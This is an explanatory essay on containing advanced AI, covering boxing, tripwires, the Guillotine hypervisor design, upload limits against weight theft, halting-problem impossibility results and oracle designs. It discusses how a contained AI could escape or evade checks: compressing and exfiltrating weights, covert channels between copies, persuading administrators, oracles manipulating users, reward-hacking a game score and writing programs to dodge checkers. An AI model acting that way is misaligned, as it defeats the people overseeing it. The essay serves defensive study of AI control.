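*S* may include systems with any goals, but whether a container can hold them depends on their abilities. A container that holds every system with the hacking skills of a good student may not hold one that hacks better than any expert. The question "Is it contained?" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which effects are allowed and how capable a system the container must hold.

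Containment differs from four other safeguards. Alignment concerns a system's goals, whereas a sound container holds even a system whose goals include escape. Monitoring shows people what a system is doing, but limits it only if someone acts on the alarm in time. Shutdown stops further activity but cannot recall a message already sent. Restricting who may use a system limits its users, but ten vetted customers could still be using an agent that can reach the whole internet.

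*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) instead calls a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to predict whether any possible program will cause harm, and the paper proves that no general procedure can do this. A designer can draw up a permitted set of effects without making any such prediction. But that set may exclude many useful effects and include some harmful ones, so a system contained in this way is not necessarily safe.

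Switching off an AI system meets the definition of containment only if its weights are secure and it left nothing running elsewhere. The weights remain on a disk after the shutdown, and someone could copy them and run the system on another machine. Even with these conditions, containment is easy when nobody needs the system to do anything.

An oracle, a system that can only answer questions, is harder to classify. Suppose it prints a recipe and a reader who follows it is poisoned. If the designer counts only what appears on the screen, the oracle stayed within its limits. If the designer also counts what readers do, no oracle with human readers is contained, because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with an answer. It is more practical to draw the boundary at the screen and treat readers' judgement as a second safeguard that may fail independently.

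An agent with a filtered internet connection often looks better contained than it is. Suppose the filter allows requests to two hundred approved sites. Each request carries information out, and the site may act on it, for example by publishing a comment or starting a program. Lampson's rule requires anything a confined program calls to be confined or trusted, and most of those sites will be neither. Somebody would have to check what each site does with the agent's requests before claiming that the filter limits the agent's effects. A designer could avoid much of that checking by copying the pages the agent needs onto a machine inside the boundary.

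### Bostrom's four ways of limiting a system

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed four ways to limit what an AI can do, which the philosopher John Danaher summarised for IEET in 2014. The first, boxing, is containment in the sense above. A physical box denies the AI robot arms and other devices. An informational box restricts what goes in and out, in the extreme case allowing only typed questions and yes-or-no answers. Bostrom worried that a box might have subtle faults and give people a false sense of security. For example, a processor can emit radio waves, so a sealed room may also need a metal cage to block them. Danaher suggests that few readers would have thought of this. Lampson admitted in 1973 that there was probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

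The second way is to arrange incentives so that the AI gets more of what it wants by cooperating. In Bostrom's most developed example, the AI wants secret strings of numbers, which people hand over one at a time and will destroy if it tries to seize them. The first string gives it 99% of all the value it could ever get, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose disobeying carries a 2% risk of losing the next string, and obeying carries a 1% risk. Obeying is then worth about 99% of the remaining value, while disobeying is worth only about 98%, even if the AI then gets every later string. The AI therefore obeys, but only if it wants what its makers intended it to want and believes their figures. Bostrom added that it might distrust the people in charge of the strings and take dangerous precautions. Since incentives work through a system's goals, they are closer to alignment than to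 containment.

Stunting means giving the system slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. The system may overcome these limits if they are too loose, and is useless if they are too tight. Restricting its data is also not fully reliable, because facts about one subject can imply a lot about others. Stunting makes the system easier to contain by reducing its abilities, but doesn't by itself limit the system's effects.

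A tripwire shuts the system down if a detector finds an escape attempt, an unexpected ability or a suspicious change in its internal processing. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence* also suggests baiting tripwires with "honey pots", opportunities that only a badly behaved system would take. The value of tripwires depends on what the detector can recognise, and an innovative system might do something that nobody had thought to detect. Bostrom also feared that developers would weaken tripwires that kept interrupting their work.

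### Containers for testing

Engineers have to test a system before they can know what it does. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) therefore gives containment two aims: to stop the system from tampering with its environment without authorisation, and to keep people's observations of the system trustworthy. A laboratory could achieve the first and fail at the second if, for instance, a system that never left the building could edit the log of its own test.

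Babcock and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to play *Super Mario Brothers* with the sole goal of maximizing its score. Human players have already found bugs that let them skip to the victory screen or even run their own code on the console. The program would treat such bugs as part of the game, and exploiting them could greatly raise its score. It might set its score to the largest number the console can store, then find that the computer running the game can store a larger one. By that point it would be operating outside the game, on a real machine. Babcock and colleagues point out that even the tests used to decide whether a system is safe to study may be dangerous.

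A container should block unintended channels, protect logs, support checks that the system cannot disable, make runs repeatable, allow a complete reset and keep separate tests apart. Repeatability matters because engineers who see something strange need to run the same test again with more instruments attached. If the system can draw on a source of randomness that the engineers do not control, it may behave differently the second time. Disconnecting the computer from the internet, known as air-gapping, helps only with blocking unintended channels.

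### What would have to hold at each layer

Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) believe *Guillotine* is the first detailed proposal for confining AI at the level of computer systems. It combines a hypervisor, a layer that runs another system and controls its access to the hardware, with special chips, physical switches and regulations. Guillotine is only a design, but it is specific enough to show what each layer of a container has to do.

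#### Hardware and power

The system must not be able to alter its hardware, add to it or keep it running against its operators' wishes. On an ordinary server, a program and the hypervisor that controls it share processor cores, and information about one can leak to the other. Guillotine, a design by Mickens and colleagues, gives the hypervisor its own cores and memory, with no wires through which the model could reach them. The hypervisor can pause the model, read its memory, and prevent it from creating new executable code. Even to use the graphics chips that do most of its arithmetic, the model must leave a request in shared memory, and the hypervisor decides whether to carry it out. Mickens and colleagues accept that this would make models more expensive to run but do not estimate by how much.

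Inspectors could look for broken seals on tamper-evident cases, and would also need to check that nobody had been talked into installing extra equipment. To test the power supply, they could simply cut it. In Guillotine, the hypervisor and the operators' console exchange regular signals, and if the signals stop, the machine goes offline. The design has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens |
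|---|---|
| Standard | The model communicates under the normal restrictions |
| Probation | Operators restrict its inputs or outputs, or log more of them |
| Severed | It cannot communicate, but stays powered so that people can examine it |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The switches damage the cables, so someone has to replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical means destroys the installation |

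The science writer Brian Clegg, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, thought that Bostrom had not sufficiently considered pulling the plug by hand, if necessary at the power station. This is a reasonable last resort if the system runs in only one place and somebody knows when to act. The earlier levels are meant to help people know when that is.

#### Software and proof

The software that enforces the limits must have no flaw that the system could exploit. But in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) report that every major sandboxing product they looked up in a public database of security flaws had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They recommend using several different kinds of containment in layers, so that a single flaw does not let the system through all of them.

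Testing can find mistakes but cannot show that none are left. Formal verification can show more, because engineers write a mathematical specification of what a program should do and then prove, with a computer checking each step, that the code meets it. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers published their proof in 2009. Mickens and colleagues cite it as evidence that a hypervisor could be proved free of whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. They want such a proof for Guillotine's hypervisor, and keep it simple partly for that reason. The original seL4 proof covered fewer than 10,000 lines of C code and took many person-years.

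A proof about a system holds only if its assumptions are true, and it establishes only the properties in its specification. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that the compiler translated the code faithfully. Some memory chips violate the first assumption. Researchers have shown that a program can corrupt the data stored in them just by the way it uses the memory. Even when the assumptions hold, a program proven to give the right outputs could still send a message through their timing, and a hypervisor proven to enforce its rules could be enforcing unwise ones.

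Guillotine also relies on a detector that recognises misbehaviour and raises the alarm. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box and sketch a few ways to build one, so this part is much less certain than the rest. For a truly innovative AI, the missing wires are more trustworthy than the detector because they do not depend on anyone recognising a new idea as dangerous.

#### Network

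Operators must know about and control every connection. In Guillotine, all communication goes through "ports" that the hypervisor grants, monitors and can withdraw. When the hypervisor contacts an outside computer, it also identifies itself as running a potentially dangerous model. Operators can inspect the cables and compare the traffic that the hypervisor reports with readings from separate meters on the line.

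An air gap is hard to maintain because engineers sometimes make an unofficial connection to get around a technical problem. A large model also needs many machines that exchange data quickly. Babcock and colleagues expected such a cluster to need trusted enforcement on every machine, and observed that existing sandboxes were not designed to provide it.

#### Weights

If the weights get out, limits on the original machine no longer constrain the copy. Unlike a password, however, the weights of a large model make up an enormous file. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time it takes to send is

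$$t = \frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{\text{line speed in bits per second}}$$

Sending a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and about 250,000 years at one bit per second. Compression may shorten these times. Brown and Mazeika report in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that an attacker could compress weights up to sixteenfold with little loss.

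| Line speed | One terabyte | After sixteenfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days |
| 1 kilobit per second | 250 years | 16 years |
| 1 bit per second | 250,000 years | 16,000 years |

A limit on the total amount of outgoing data could therefore keep the weights from leaving even if an attacker controlled every computer behind it. Ryan Greenblatt developed this idea in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). A commercial model has to send out its answers, so the limit works only if they add up to less data than the weights. At about two bytes for each token (a word or a piece of one), a terabyte holds roughly 500 billion tokens. Greenblatt suggests keeping a weaker model on both sides of the boundary and sending only the information needed to correct its predictions.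 If that brought each token down to a tenth of a bit, which he considers optimistic, a terabyte would hold 80 trillion tokens.

He gave the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could take the weights without physically entering the building, and about a 60% chance of being a useful defence at all. He said he was not a security expert. Anthropic has since adopted upload limits, according to Roy Rinberg, who co-wrote later work on the idea. Operators could check a limit with meters from different manufacturers and enforce it with a cable that physically cannot carry data above a certain rate. The cable is the stronger safeguard because nobody can reprogram it from inside.

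Limiting bandwidth protects large secrets much better than small ones. A page of 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits, so even the slowest line in the table would carry it in under seven hours, and a yes or no takes one second. If that page contains instructions for making a weapon, or the yes leads an operator to open a valve, the limit would not prevent the harm. An attacker who takes over the machine can also misuse the model without moving the weights.

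#### Staff

No one person should be able to relax an AI system's isolation. Guillotine has seven administrators. Five must agree to relax the isolation, but three are enough to tighten it, and the hypervisor can tighten it by itself but never relax it. To gain more freedom, a system would have to win over five administrators. It would also need five to stop the others from tightening its isolation, since any three can vote to do so. The drawback is that three mistaken or malicious administrators can shut down a useful service.

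Auditors can inspect the voting hardware and its records, and stage drills in which someone pressures staff to grant an exception. They cannot easily measure how staff would respond to a system more persuasive than any yet encountered. Babcock and colleagues also warn that employees may release a system for ideological reasons, or ignore a tripwire after too many false alarms.

#### Suppliers

A laboratory rarely makes its own chips or writes all its own software, so its container can be no more secure than the parts it buys. Those parts should have no backdoors or serious flaws. Guillotine uses remote attestation, in which a machine produces cryptographic evidence of its hardware and the software it is running, and the operators' console checks this evidence before loading a model. Attestation shows that the machine has the approved parts, but those parts may still be insecure. Babcock and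 colleagues complained in 2016 that developers usually wrote machine-learning libraries without much thought for security, and graphics chips come with very complicated software that has deep access to the machine. Laboratories can commission independent reviews of the code. They can also buy the meters on the outgoing line from a different maker, so that one supplier's flaw does not disable both the server and the meters that check it.

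#### Separation between copies

Copies of a system may run at once, or one after another on the same machine. If they can exchange information, they can share what they learn about the container, and a failed escape attempt in one test may help the next. Each machine therefore needs a full reset after every test, including its firmware, the built-in software that survives a disk wipe. A Guillotine hypervisor will not connect to another one, partly to stop models from improving one another. This blocks only direct connections, so two copies that use the same outside service might still leave messages for each other there, through what Lampson called a storage channel.

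To check the separation between copies, testers could give one copy a random number and see whether another copy ever reports it. A report would show a leak, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence of separation, because the second copy may have received the number and had no reason to reveal it.

### Choosing the level in advance

Few developers would pay for all of this while training a model with very limited abilities. Babcock and colleagues distinguish three levels of containment. Light containment is cheap and convenient, while medium containment adds noticeable costs but keeps them within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment may make the system much less useful, for example by allowing it to give only a few yes-or-no answers. They suggest matching the level to the system's expected ability. Light containment might be enough for a group that doesn't yet have a dangerous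 system, as long as the system doesn't escape before the group notices it has made a breakthrough.

The proviso is hardest to meet for a new kind of AI, because there may be no earlier systems from which to estimate its abilities. The developer has to test the system to learn its abilities, but needs a container to test it safely and can't choose the container without knowing those abilities. The only solution is to set the containment level for the highest ability the system could plausibly reach and relax it later, so some harmless systems will spend time in an expensive container.

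The choice has to come before training, because abilities appear during training. A developer who runs tests once a week could be surprised by up to a week of progress, and a system may be able to act on its surroundings while it learns. Guillotine's threat model leaves this out, since it covers only models that have finished training and are in use. Guillotine also stops a model from introducing new code, partly to prevent it from improving itself, but training changes the model by design.

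Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continually, so there would never be a finished model to move into the container. Such agents would also break Lampson's first condition, that a confined program must keep no memory between calls. The operators could still wipe the system regularly, but this would erase the experience that was supposed to make it useful.

A system is in one respect easier to contain during training, because it has no customers to serve. Redwood Research's proposal includes a separate data centre for training, with tighter upload limits than a commercial service could accept. The restrictions would begin when training did, so people and equipment could move freely during setup. Researchers could work on a neighbouring network inside the outer boundary, so that most of their data never had to leave. After training, staff would carry the weights to the machines that serve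 the public, and the developer would have to decide beforehand which test results would justify that move.

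## Whether containment can be proved impossible

No level of containment would be worth attempting if somebody had proved that a superintelligence will always get out. In January 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues published what sounded like such a proof, and it received a lot of press attention. The proof is short and correct, but it shows only that no single procedure can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether running it would harm people. The title, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, is a much stronger claim that depends on a few assumptions that are easy to miss.

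### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that adds two numbers finishes, while one that keeps counting upwards does not. Reading a program often doesn't reveal which kind it is. Running it can show that it stops, but not that it never will, because a program still running after a year might stop tomorrow. The halting problem is to write a checker that takes the text of any program and any input, and correctly reports in finite time whether the program will stop on that input.

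Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write a checker that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent result. If such a checker existed, we could use it in a new program called Contrary. Contrary would take the text of a program and run the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the answer was yes, Contrary would loop forever, and if the answer was no, it would stop. Given its own text, Contrary would therefore do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong whichever answer it gave. A more sophisticated checker would also fail, because the proof does not depend on how the checker works.

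Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, which means that no procedure gets every instance right. Many instances may still be easy.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues begin with what they call a best case, in which people have already confined a superintelligence perfectly and experts want to test it to decide whether to let it out. Let *R* be its program and *D* its input, the state of the world. The experts need two functions. Harm(*R*, *D*) determines whether running *R* on *D* would harm people, and Control(*R*, *D*) uses that result to block or allow the run. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume, in the experts' favor, that someone can define harm precisely enough for a computer.

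The next step is to build a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program *T* and any input *I*, and does two things in order:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Harm people.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if the first one finishes. Therefore

$$\text{Harm}\big(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)\big) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ stops on } I$$

Anyone who had a perfect Harm function could use it to solve the halting problem. To find out whether *T* stops on *I*, they would put both into HaltHarm and use the Harm function to check whether the result is harmful. Since nobody can solve the halting problem, there is no perfect Harm function, and no perfect Control function either.

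So far this is a theorem about arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that *R* can imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program given its text. They also assume that *D* includes every input such a machine could receive, and that the language in which *R* is written contains at least one operation that harms people and takes a finite time. A superintelligence of this kind could run HaltHarm, so predicting whether it will do harm can be as hard as predicting whether *T* will stop.

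### A program that tests Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could take these even numbers in turn and look for such a pair: 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5, and so on. It would do harm if it ever found an even number with no such pair, and otherwise move on to the next one. Pérez-Acle (2026) works through the same example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*.

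This program is harmless if Goldbach's conjecture is true and harmful if it is false. A perfect checker would therefore have to settle the conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to do for nearly three centuries. A cautious checker would block the program because it cannot establish that the program is harmless, and this would inconvenience hardly anyone.

A less strict gatekeeper could run it with a time limit. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. A computer that tested a billion even numbers a second would need about 63 years to get that far, so the gatekeeper could safely let it run for 60 years. Neither gatekeeper counts as a Control function in the paper's sense, because Control has to allow every harmless run, however long it lasts.

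Open cases can also be settled. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes, is equivalent to the claim that a certain search through the whole numbers never succeeds. Someone could also write a program that runs this search and does harm if it succeeds. Until November 2026, nobody could have certified that program as safe. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude and written in Lean. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that day that experts still had to confirm that the code stated the problem correctly. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the Lean community confirmed both the statement and the proof the next day.

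A checker with that proof could now approve the program, although the halting problem remains unsolvable. The proof is about 17 million lines long, so approving even a very short program can take an enormous amount of work.

### Does the proof apply to a real system?

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), traces the core of the argument to Rice's theorem. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide whether what a program computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. But engineers want to know about particular programs. CSER points out that we can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

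This reply needs refining, because HaltHarm is itself a particular program, and the proof varies its input. If a general-purpose system will run any program a user gives it, and can also do harm, no checker can correctly judge every input. CSER's stronger reply is that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs in this way. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program step by step, but we don't consider people unpredictable in principle, since they have reasons for the procedures they follow. CSER accepts that a complicated AI may still have consequences that nobody predicts in practice.

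Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the suggestion of building a system that can be checked. They wrote that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of program, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This fairly describes what people want from AI, and today's agents already write and run their own code, so there is good reason to doubt that anyone will ever verify everything such a system might do. But the designer of a container needs to verify only the container, which can be far simpler than the system inside it.

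#### Isolation without prediction

The proof that people cannot contain a superintelligence relies on a perfect container for the program *T*. In HaltHarm, *T* can be any program, including a superintelligence, and running it must be harmless, or the harm might occur before the second step. Alfonseca and colleagues say it is harmless because a Turing machine is isolated from the external world, so they don't need to predict what *T* will do.

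All the harm in the proof comes from one explicit operation, which *R* can access because of the assumption about superintelligence. Boxing is meant to remove that access. Whether engineers can do this and still have a useful machine is a hard question that can't be settled by the halting problem.

#### Errors on the safe side

The impossibility proof also relies heavily on the requirement to allow every harmless run. Without it, a gatekeeper could be perfectly safe by refusing everything, and more useful gatekeepers are possible too. Pérez-Acle gives the example of the Linux operating system's verifier for small extension programs, called eBPF programs. The verifier admits a program only if it can prove the program safe, and rejects all others, including some safe ones.

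Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checkers are possible, but say that even the best will have an error rate above zero, though it can be arbitrarily small. This is true of a checker that must correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless. But a checker that can reject programs it cannot classify can block every harmful program, so that its only errors are rejections of harmless ones. A real checker may also have bugs or use an incomplete definition of harm. Those errors would be serious, but they don't come from the limits of computation.

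#### Finite memory

Real computers, unlike Turing machines, have limited memory. A computer with *m* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible states. If it runs for more steps than that with no new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself for ever. A checker could in principle monitor it for that many steps and then correctly determine whether it ever causes harm. The harming problem is therefore decidable for physical machines.

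This objection is sound but of little practical use. With 80 bits, a supercomputer that simulated 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would need about two weeks. With a million bits, which is only 125 kilobytes, the number of steps has about 300,000 digits. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses these two sizes to separate what people might check in practice from what they could check only in theory.

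Very small programs can also be hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the "busy beaver", the simple Turing machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all those with the same number of internal states. The best five-state machine they knew of stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others had not been shown to run for ever. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. With six states, the record when they wrote was more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps.

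The claim that no universal checker exists survives these objections. Alfonseca and colleagues seem to have moved some way towards this narrower claim. Their 2016 abstract calls "such containment" impossible in principle. The published abstract changes this to "total containment", though the paper's title stayed the same.

### Newer results

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend the argument or look for ways around it. Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI for alignment, and propose building systems that always halt. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces, so a single step always finishes. A second program can then check the output and replace it with something harmless if it fails the check. Turning the model into an agent removes the guarantee of halting, because the agent's loop may never end. Melo and colleagues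 would restore it with a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

Ensuring that a system halts makes it possible to determine whether the system is aligned, but does not make it aligned. This also requires that someone has already written the program that judges alignment. For a truly innovative AI, writing that program may be the hardest part.

Pérez-Acle, in a preprint from November 2026, asks which rules a gatekeeper could enforce with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. If the rule is never to perform some forbidden action, the gatekeeper can prove every violation by running the program until the action occurs, but cannot prove every case of compliance. If the rule is never to reveal a secret, the gatekeeper cannot prove every violation or every case of compliance. It can detect some leaks by running the program twice with different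 secrets and comparing what the two runs publish. In other leaks, the only difference is that one run stops publishing, and the gatekeeper cannot tell in any finite time whether that run has stopped for good or is only slow.

Time limits make all these questions answerable, but Pérez-Acle proves that answering them can still be slow. The proof uses a relative of Contrary, a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker reports. Any answer the checker gives about this program well before the time limit is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore spend roughly the whole time allowed on some programs, and could just as well run them in a sandbox.

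Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of which took a forbidden action. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30% of those that did so. A 32-step test missed 0.2%, and a 128-step test missed none. So programs that take a forbidden action usually do so early if nobody designed them to evade the test. This is less reassuring about a truly innovative AI, because an agent that has encountered a checker could write its next program to evade it.

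Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that no algorithm can decide in general whether a self-modifying system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. He thinks a lasting safety certificate is possible only for a narrow AI whose behaviour has stopped changing. His reply to Melo and colleagues is that a proof about one finite machine does not cover whatever that machine turns itself into.

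However, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify a fixed system at a given moment. A developer could therefore check each new version before running it, and reject any modification that is too hard to check. This would slow self-improvement, perhaps more than a company with competitors would accept, but it is logically possible. A container also doesn't need a new proof every time the system inside changes, as long as the system cannot alter the container and its abilities stay within what the container was built to hold.

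*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) combines the halting problem with Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. It argues that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in ways nobody can predict. Even if that is right, unpredictable behaviour can have limited effects, as it did in Turing's sixteen-digit program.

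### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that people may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. They infer that no procedure can decide which programs are superintelligent, because superintelligence is a property that some programs would have and others would lack.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replies that Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend entirely on a program's outputs. Intelligence also seems to depend on how the program reaches them, and especially on how fast. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have been less inclined to call it intelligent, even if its answers had been the same. If intelligence does depend on more than outputs, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, and the claim is unproven. Fox raises a similar objection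 about containment. A program might write a secret in its memory and erase it before giving an innocent answer, and anyone watching the memory would learn the secret. This is a good reason to include more than outputs in a definition of containment, but it doesn't undermine the HaltHarm proof, which doesn't use Rice's theorem.

The claim about intelligence can probably still be proved with another construction. If a superintelligent program exists, it can be altered so that, before answering its *n*th question, it runs *T* on *I* for *n* steps. It then answers with nonsense if *T* has stopped, and as well as before if not. The delay is tiny for any realistic number of questions, so speed is no longer an issue. The altered program remains superintelligent for ever only if *T* never stops, so deciding whether it remains superintelligent would again solve the halting problem.

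This hardly matters for recognising an actual superintelligence, because people would give the system hard problems and check its solutions rather than read the code of every possible program. If it settled a hundred open questions across several sciences, they would have good evidence of its ability, even if they could not rule out its producing nonsense next year. Showing that a system *lacks* an ability is much harder, because it may be holding back.

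### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who co-wrote the work on containers for testing AI, thinks the problem goes well beyond checking programs. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He concludes that it cannot do so fully, and that the best we can hope for is "safer" AI, which will never be 100% safe.

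Yampolskiy argues partly from the burden of proof. He observes that computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, yet nobody has shown that the control problem is solvable even in principle. That is a reasonable complaint about a field that builds systems before asking whether they can be controlled, but the lack of a proof doesn't show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between a mathematical proof of impossibility and "I can't see any way to do that", and he sets out to provide the proof. The undecidability theorems do prove impossibility, but only for a universal checker, one that must work on every possible program.

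Yampolskiy also analyses the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons that a solution for this case would cover the easier ones, and that progress will eventually force people to face it. But even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence, it may still be possible to control something weaker, and he agrees that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable. A truly innovative AI could fall anywhere between the two. He regards limits on a system's capabilities as temporary at best, but they could be enough for the systems that arrive before a superintelligence.

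His most important claim is that, when humanity's survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Taken literally, this seems wrong, since reducing a one-off risk of extinction from 10% to 1% would save 720 million lives in expectation. He has a better case if the risk recurs. At 1% a year, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 90%, which is still not safe but is a worthwhile improvement.

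## Why a useful system is hard to isolate

People build an AI to use its output, and any output affects the world. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether people could raise an AI inside a simulated world and study it there before giving it access to their own. He concluded that a truly leakproof arrangement is "impossible, or at least pointless". To be useful or even interesting, the AI must affect people somehow, if only because they observe it, and the people who observe it can let it out.

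The claim that completely isolating an AI is pointless is much easier to defend than the claim that it is impossible. A sealed machine that nobody ever looks at is contained, but nobody would pay to run it. To argue that isolation is impossible, Chalmers assumed that a superintelligence could work out from human texts or conversation what would persuade its keepers to release it. He was more hopeful about early, weaker systems. Containing those depends largely on what people want from the system and whether they can check its output before it takes effect.

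### Oracles

An oracle is an AI that may only answer questions, so a person has to carry out its advice. This makes it slower to use and rules out jobs, such as steering a car, in which nobody has time to read an answer first. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable problems even with this narrow use. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, but still potentially dangerous.

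An isolated system can still influence the world through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a perfect box and an oracle that aims to escape. They point out that it might trick its users, feign benevolence, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. An oracle that does not aim to escape can also cause trouble. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that if an oracle is rewarded for predictions that come true and has a lot of freedom in how to phrase them, it may choose a phrasing that makes the prediction come true. People who ask about future dangers usually want a warning that somebody can act on to prevent the predicted harm.

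Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with fictional companies whose profits depend partly on what the oracle publicly predicts:

$$\text{actual profit} = 0.7 \times \text{profit without a forecast} + 0.6 \times \text{forecast}$$

If a company would have made a profit of 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 7.8 and the oracle is wrong. The forecast that comes true is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle that optimized only for accuracy would therefore raise this company's profit by 75%, although nobody had asked it to.

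Their remedy is a "counterfactual oracle". On rare, random occasions, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer. At all other times, it shuts the oracle down without a reward before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

$$R = I \times S(F, o)$$

where *I* is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't, *F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a scoring rule under which an honest estimate does best on average. The oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network this way, and its error on the hidden forecasts fell to zero. Its error on the published ones did not, because it was describing a world in which nobody had seen them.

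An automatic system must also be able to score the oracle's answers. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody runs the trial even when the answer stays hidden. A more basic weakness is that the scheme, like Bostrom's secret strings of numbers, relies on the oracle pursuing its reward. If training has given it a different goal, as happened with the program that ran past the coin, the guarantee no longer holds.

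Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a list of answers that people already consider safe, in the extreme case only yes and no. Even yes-or-no answers can be useful, since twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one item from about a million. But people have to supply those items, so the oracle can't tell them an idea that nobody has had, and such ideas are the main reason to want a truly innovative AI.

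Even then, an oracle's answers can influence events. If it names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and push the price up. Safe answers can also combine into an unsafe one. Suppose people are confident that no five-bit message is dangerous and ask two oracles for five bits each. Together, the answers form one of 1,024 ten-bit messages that nobody has vetted. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying and rewarding each answer before asking for the next, but half an answer may be impossible to verify alone. And a page of text takes only about 24,000 yes-or-no answers, so a patient user could recreate an ordinary oracle by asking enough questions.

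In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) asks why such a capable AI would not act in the world or try to change its containment. A natural reply is that without goals it would have no reason to, but whether a system without goals can be as inventive as one that pursues them is an open question. The same paper raises a problem for an entirely obedient oracle. Advice that helps one user defend himself may also let him sabotage an opponent, who may be another user, so somebody has to decide whom the oracle should favour.

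### How well people can check the output

A small output is not necessarily easy to check. The table compares six things that people might want from an AI.

| Output | How people can check it before use | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | By finding the answer another way | They usually asked because they had no other way |
| Machine-checked proof | A program checks every step | The formal statement may not match the question |
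| Scientific explanation | Experiments, sometimes over years | It may fail in cases that nobody tested |
| Design | Inspection, simulation and prototypes | Faults may appear only under unusual conditions |
| Computer code | Reading and tests, or a proof if it is short | It may do something that no test triggers |
| Direct action | Only by predicting the effects | Nobody may be able to undo it |

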